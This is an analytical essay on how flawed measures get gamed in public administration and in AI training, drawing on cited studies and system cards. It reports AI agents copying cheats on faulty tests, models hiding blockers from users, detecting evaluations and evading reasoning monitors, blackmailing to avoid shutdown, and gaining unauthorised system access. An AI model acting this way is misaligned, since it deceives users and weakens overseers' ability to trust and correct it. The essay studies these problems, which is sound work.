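Agents may infer from the label that the system tolerates cheating, and learn from the code a method that works. Both seem to matter. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so the label had an effect separate from the code's. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

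A warning from an honest teammate helped most when it came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record carried no label, compared with 82 per cent if the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Yet on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes,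 the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The influence therefore seems to have depended largely on what the agent could see at the time, which makes sense because the experiments did not retrain the models.

The models also differed greatly. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model in another team's study, so the ranking may depend on the task.

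All of these tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. There are signs of similar behaviour in less artificial settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes mathematical agents that found false proofs in a shared library, because the platform automatically added every proof its checker accepted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a 2026 incident in which agents seem to have picked up bad behaviour from a message board. They probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly it influenced them. Bevan and Hood expected honest hospital managers to start gaming once they saw others rewarded for it, but managers have careers to protect, and Vaid's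 experiments do not show that the agents had a comparable motive.

### What OpenAI's newest models leave out

Developers test for such behaviour before they release a model, and some results have improved sharply. In one of OpenAI's tests, models faced difficult or impossible tasks without the safeguards the company uses in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permitted targets in 48 per cent of cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none.

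The November 2026 results were more mixed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced the omissions.

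An omission like this can do more harm than an obvious failure. A manager who receives a sales report that looks complete may act on it without knowing that the model never found last month's figures. The pattern would fit the multitask problem if training penalised improper actions more reliably than omissions, but the test results alone cannot show that it did.

According to the company's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can detect the test, so Mowshowitz thinks that unchanged scores mean developers are losing ground. In a later post, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he gives his impression as a user, which is not based on measurement,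 that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wants it.

### The case for limiting optimisation

Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a fixed principle for when to stop optimising. They consider a gap between what developers intend and what a trained model does to be unavoidable, and the work on tails shows that strong optimisation can make such a gap harmful. To predict when this will happen, a developer would need to know how the errors are distributed, which requires a mathematical description of the true goal that nobody has. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should therefore stop early enough to leave a safety margin, or use a smaller model that cannot be optimised as far.

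They are right that the gap exists and that a high correlation on past data does not make a measure safe to maximise. But their mathematics does not establish that the harmful case is a "plausible default", as they call it. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular distributions, and in some of those, more optimisation keeps helping. Nobody has measured the tail of the error distribution for a general-purpose chatbot.

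Recent test results do not settle the question either. GPT-6 Astra stayed within its permitted targets where an earlier model often had not, so newer models are not worse on every measure. But because companies change their training data and scores between models, such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of optimising harder.

A developer who cannot predict when further training will start to make a model worse may still be able to detect it. Gao and his co-authors found the peak by checking a second score. A company could similarly have experts judge fresh samples of a model's work at intervals, keep their verdicts out of training, and stop training when the verdicts get worse. This check is less reliable if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and it does not help if the first serious failure is irreversible.

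Maier and colleagues expect such a failure. They argue that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so strong optimisation would favour agents that resist correction. If so, it would be too late to correct the problem once someone noticed it. This is a separate assumption, which some philosophers dispute and the results on tails do not establish.

They also give no rule for where to set the limit. Without knowing the breaking point, nobody can be sure that a particular limit falls short of it. The gain lost by stopping early is also uncertain. In the table of draft answers, a cut-off of 15 gives up almost nothing if the errors are normally distributed and avoids a large loss if they follow a power law. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, by contrast, the goal rises in step with the cut-off, so halving the cut-off gives up about half the gain.

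The argument for setting a ceiling in advance is most persuasive where a mistake could not be undone, because a developer who waits for results on independent checks to get worse may already have caused the harm. For a coding assistant whose errors users can find and fix, those results are a better guide to when to stop optimizing than a fixed ceiling.

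## Which lessons from public administration apply to automated systems

Governments tried several ways to limit the damage from flawed measures long before anyone trained an AI model. They used these remedies on officials, who get tired, want promotion and worry about losing their jobs. Whether a remedy also works on software depends on why it worked on people.

### Pressing less hard on a measure

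Holmstrom and Milgrom advised weakening a reward that draws too much effort away from unmeasured work, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied this advice to machines. In one of its examples, the developers of a self-driving car can fairly easily reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they will struggle to reward it for making room for other drivers.

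Suppose a self-driving car can save two minutes on a trip by driving briskly, but this forces three other drivers to brake. The developers value each minute saved at one point and count each driver forced to brake as one point lost, so brisk driving is worse by a point. But the car's sensors detect only one of the three drivers. Brisk driving is therefore recorded as gaining two points and losing one, so training favours it. If the developers cut the reward for speed to 0.4 points a minute, brisk driving gains 0.8 points and loses 1, so training favours more considerate driving.

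A smaller reward works differently on a machine. A teacher with a smaller bonus puts less effort into test preparation because effort is tiring. The car's software does not get tired, so if its score depended only on speed, halving the reward would change nothing, because the fastest trip would still score highest. The reward for speed has to be small relative to something else, such as the penalty for making others brake.

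If the sensors could not detect the other drivers, developers could not use such a penalty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that developers should then sometimes leave out even an easily measured reward. Another option is to give full marks for any trip under 30 minutes. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) recommends standards of this kind but warns that a limit can turn into a target. For example, when regulators capped the hours of airline crews, airlines scheduled crews as close to the cap as they could. Under a 30-minute standard, a car earns nothing extra by pushing through traffic to arrive in 25 minutes, but it does if it would otherwise arrive in 31.

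Developers should make an automated system optimize a measure less strongly when the measured and unmeasured results conflict. Shrinking the reward is not enough to do this, so they need a counterweight, a cap or an early stop.

### Keeping some measures for checking only

The best evidence that American pupils learned more maths under No Child Left Behind came from a test that had no consequences for their teachers. AI developers can similarly keep some tests out of training.

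In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models tested in fictional workplace scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the company tried to fix this by training a model on scenarios much like the test, the model's failures fell on the test but not on separate automated audits of its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. If Anthropic had run only the original test, it would have had little reason to look further.

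A test can lose its value even if no model trains on it. Suppose a developer makes 20 equally good versions of a model and uses a hidden test only to choose which to release. If chance typically moves each score by two points, the highest score will overstate that version's quality by about 3.7 points on average. The developer needs a second hidden test to find out how good the chosen version is.

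People also tend to attach consequences to measures intended only for checking. Manheim describes a British reading check that began as a way to find young children who needed help and became a way to grade schools. A company under pressure to release a model could likewise turn a diagnostic test into a pass-or-fail test.

Checks are more credible when the checker has no stake in the result. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models. But a reviewer who depends on the company for access has less power than an auditor who can demand it. Britain's statistics regulator has shown that an independent body can settle little when it cannot search the records itself.

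This lesson applies to machines at least as strongly as to officials, because training can exploit a score thoroughly. It also applies after release. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a March 2026 report by the US standards institute, NIST, which found that methods for monitoring AI systems in use were much less developed than methods for testing them before release.

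### Varying, combining and withholding measures

Manheim also sets out ways to make a measure harder to game. He thinks poorly designed metrics will be exploited in machine learning as well as in management, but his methods have different drawbacks when applied to machines. The table shows the drawbacks he describes with people, then how each method is likely to work in training or testing an AI system.

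| Method | Cost with people | Likely effect with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Use several measures | People may not know which to concentrate on, and each measure can invite its own gaming | Helps if the measures do not share a weakness |
| Combine them into one score | The total is harder to understand and may not represent a coherent goal | Training may raise whichever part is easiest to raise |
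| Keep the measure secret | It seems unfair, and people work it out over time | The system has no sense of unfairness, but test questions can leak into training data |
| Choose some measures or weights afterwards | It delays feedback and allows favouritism | Suits a final check, but training needs a score as it goes along |
| Choose measures or weights at random | It seems unfair and weakens motivation | Random weights do little, but random choice from many tests can help |
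| Use human judgement | It takes time and rewards flattery | It is too slow for most training, and still rewards flattery |

Randomly varying how much each measure counts may lead an official who faces one appraisal a year to play safe by attending to all of them, but it does little in training, because the software adjusts the model over a huge number of attempts. If a measure counts for one point on half the attempts and nothing on the rest, the model learns roughly what it would if the measure always counted for half a point. Choosing tests at random works better, because a model that might face any of 500 programming tests will do badly if it has learned to pass only one.

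Adding measures also fails if the same trick works on all of them. Manheim's example is testing pupils in more subjects when they are cheating on the tests. Similarly, an AI developer might use three AI graders to mark a model's answers, but if all three reward confident prose, a confident wrong answer will get a higher score from each.

An article in Issues in Science and Technology therefore recommends measures that constrain one another. For a hiring system, it suggests checking how accurately the system identifies good candidates, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it performs as well on new kinds of applicant. It also recommends keeping the results separate, because a single score can hide a loss on one measure. This is sound advice for a regulator, but it is harder to follow in training, where the software generally needs one number. Somebody then has to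 choose the weights that Tirole said no government could fix in advance.

### Relying on norms and reasons

No set of measures covers every case, so public bodies also rely on their staff to understand what the work is for, as in the cooperative section of Blau's employment office, and to use their judgement, as in the purchasing trial in Punjab.

Contracts have similar gaps. A seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover hurricanes or rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system's reward is incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract. Designers cannot foresee every situation, have limited time, and do not know how to express some of what they care about.

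One example is a robot that earns points for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because doing so doesn't affect its score. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase. She knows that her contract has unwritten terms, and that she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did not think developers could solve this by listing a community's norms, because the right answer depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the vase may not matter, unless those people hold it sacred. They concluded that a robot would need some way to consult outside norms, as the person does. Today's language models can readily explain why the vase matters, so the harder problem is getting them to act accordingly.

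Kutasov and colleagues tested whether it helps to train a model on reasons as well as good conduct. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often each version blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Size | Misconduct in the test |
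|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI resists a temptation like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test, yet they worked as well as a set 28 times larger. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to avoid one kind of trap. The most important step in producing the examples was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

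Other results are mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, had models read documents about the principles they should follow before training them on examples of behaviour. Two models that saw identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which principles they had read about. OpenAI found that rewarding beneficial traits in one area improved behaviour in seemingly unrelated ones. But its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI made little difference to a model in realistic tests. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow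 contexts.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed a sign of this narrowness in Kutasov's own experiments. Before the new training, it behaved considerably worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. It seems to have learned how Claude should behave without fully applying this to AIs with other names.

Training on reasons therefore looks better than training on conduct alone, but it is too unreliable to replace other checks. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that it would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Commitment to public service has a similar limit, since many of the English hospital managers who gamed their targets probably believed in the health service.

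### Delegating by procedure

Legislatures regularly delegate decisions to agencies that know more than they do, and administrative law sets the conditions. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) uses American administrative law as a model for deciding which parts of AI regulation to hand to AI systems. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. The agency usually has to invite public comment on new rules, consider the evidence and give its true reasons rather than a justification it thought of later. A judge who cannot tell whether a pollution limit is scientifically right can still check whether the agency did these things.

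Under Caputo's proposal, an AI system might work out how capable a new model must be before it needs a full safety evaluation. The system would follow clear guidance and explain its reasoning, and an accountable person would accept or reject the result. Caputo would keep people much more closely involved in decisions such as the military use of autonomous AI.

An appeal protects other people only if the agency has to change its rule when it loses. Robodebt shows the limits of appeals without that requirement, since income averaging continued after people had appealed successfully.

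The duty to give true reasons is hard to enforce on an automated system. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A system could write a lawful justification that had little to do with how it reached its decision. Officials can do this too, but a court can check their stated reasons by reading their emails and questioning their colleagues.

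Overseers might learn something from how willingly a system refers decisions to people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a badly aligned system loses more by referring decisions, because a person is more likely to overrule it. They also acknowledge a weakness in the idea, since the system could refer many harmless decisions and keep the harmful ones to itself.

Rules about AI can also fail to achieve their purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, draws a warning from US efforts in the 1990s to keep supercomputers from countries that might use them to design weapons. In 1991 the government restricted exports of machines that could perform more than 195 million operations a second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that it had to raise the limit repeatedly, and the limit reached 85 billion in 2000. By then people could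 link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept the same kind of limit until 2006. Rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power have the same weakness, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less.

The article recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and changing it quickly if it does not. It also notes that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality and that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. Issues in Science and Technology proposes a stronger version, in which every major AI evaluation would expire unless someone shows that it still works.

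A stable procedure can also help people who want to abuse it. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a formal model to show how making AI decisions reviewable can at first improve oversight and later weaken it. A new government could learn which requests the system approves and make those requests for an improper purpose, while each decision still looked lawful. This result is theoretical, but it is a good reason to review the pattern of decisions as well as individual cases.

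Administrative law is most useful for governing the agency that uses an AI system. Ministers can require officials to publish the system's objective, hear appeals and change the rule when an appeal succeeds. Administrative law is less useful for governing the system itself until researchers can reliably check the reasons the system gives.

### How machines differ from officials

**Training changes the system itself.** An incentive gives officials a reason to act differently, but they bring their own motives to work and usually keep them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI system, by contrast, gets its goal from its designer, so in principle their goals match. In their view, a conflict arises when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. A developer can try to retrain a system to give more weight to claimants' interests, which a ministry cannot do with its clerks.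 But a model that learns reward hacking in training may also misbehave elsewhere, whereas a badly chosen bonus mostly affects the work it rewards.

Issues in Science and Technology adds that people often ignore even obvious ways to improve their scores, whereas AI models have no comparable restraint. This is true for scores that developers use in training, but too strong for tests that they successfully keep out of training.

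**Copies of a model share its flaws.** Suppose each of 1,000 officials has a 2 per cent chance of misreading a new rule, independently of the others. About 20 will probably get it wrong, and their colleagues may notice. If an agency replaces them all with copies of one model that has the same 2 per cent chance, there is a 2 per cent chance that all 1,000 copies misread the rule and a 98 per cent chance that none does. The expected number of errors is the same, but the agency has lost the colleagues who would have disagreed. However, a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy at once, which is much easier than finding and retraining 20 officials.

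**Developers can test a system thousands of times.** They can give it the same benefit claim with only the applicant's name changed. This test would not work on a clerk who remembers the first version. If a system passes 3,000 varied tests without a failure, developers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 such cases. That could still mean 1,000 failures in a million claims. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real cases and the system treats both the same way.

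An AI model may not treat tests and real use the same way. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have no misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it had realised they were tests. Reading a model's answers may not be enough to detect this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal states into ordinary language. The tool revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these cases by other methods, which they needed to do because the tool's training does not directly reward faithful descriptions.

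Companies have cheated on tests this way too. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. Engineers had to design that deception, but a trained model might learn something similar without anyone intending it.

An AI system has no career, salary or professional licence to lose, so penalties have to fall on the people who build and use it. English hospital managers, by contrast, feared for their jobs, and a doctor who falsifies records can lose the right to practise. An AI system also has less reason than a Soviet factory manager to hold back this year to get an easier target next year, unless its training gives it such a reason.

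**A machine can act faster than auditors can check.** At its peak, Robodebt sent 80,000 notices in four weeks, so an audit at the end of that time would have been too late to stop any of them. An AI agent can do serious damage in much less time. Agencies therefore need limits that take effect automatically, such as a cap on how many debts a system can raise before someone checks a sample. A cap would also slow down a system that works well, so it makes most sense where mistakes are hard to reverse.

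### Partial success and its limits

Because of these differences, some people think the comparison with bureaucracy is misleading. They argue that governments have tried for a century to prevent gaming and have failed even with officials no cleverer than their overseers. Robert Moses controlled much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1960s without ever winning an election. He helped write the laws that gave him his powers, including one that let his bridge authority keep borrowing and so avoid being wound up. If elections and courts could not restrain him, they are unlikely to restrain an AI system more capable than everyone who oversees it.

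Others reply that bureaucracies succeed often enough to be worth copying. Waiting times in England did fall, and Indian pupils learned more when their teachers earned bonuses. Caputo calls administrative law imperfect but points out that it has guided decades of contested decisions. He also thinks people may eventually have a better understanding of why AI systems act as they do than of why other people do, which would make AI systems easier to oversee than officials. That depends on research into models' internal workings advancing faster than models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down.

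The optimists have the better argument about systems whose mistakes people can find and reverse, and the sceptics about systems that could prevent people from doing so. A benefits agency does not need a perfect objective if claimants can appeal, auditors can test the software and ministers can switch it off. Robert Moses lost his last important post in 1968 because the governor still had the power to merge his authority into a larger one.
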